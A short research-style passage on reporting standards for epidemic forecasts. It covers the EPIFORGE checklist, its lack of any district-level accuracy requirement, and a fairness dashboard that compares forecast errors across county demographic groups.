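
The main guideline for publishing epidemic forecasts is EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues developed it with a panel of 46 modellers and forecast users, and published it in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (2021). Under the checklist, researchers should describe their data and how they processed them, and say whether they made the forecasts in real time or afterwards. They should also justify their accuracy measure and forecast horizon, explain the uncertainty, and compare the model with a simple benchmark where possible.

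None of the 19 items requires results by district. To meet the closest ones, researchers must describe the forecast's weaknesses, its implications for public health decisions and how well it might apply to other populations. A paper could do this with a paragraph of discussion and a single national RMSE.

Pollett and colleagues intended the EPIFORGE checklist as a standard for reporting, not as advice on how to make forecasts. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of dengue and similar diseases, scored studies on nine criteria based on the checklist. A high score means a study reported its methods well, but its maps could still be wrong in many districts.

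Abrar and colleagues want forecasters to publish fairness measures alongside accuracy, and built a dashboard that reports both for each model. It compares error per resident between counties where Hispanic people are the largest group and counties where White people are. Across forecast horizons and phases of the pandemic, the ratio of the two errors ranged from 1.23 to 1.33 for one model and from 1.17 to 4.77 for another. A similar table could list each district's bias, average error, baseline error, missed outbreaks and false alarms, and would fit in a paper's supplement even for a country with 300 districts.
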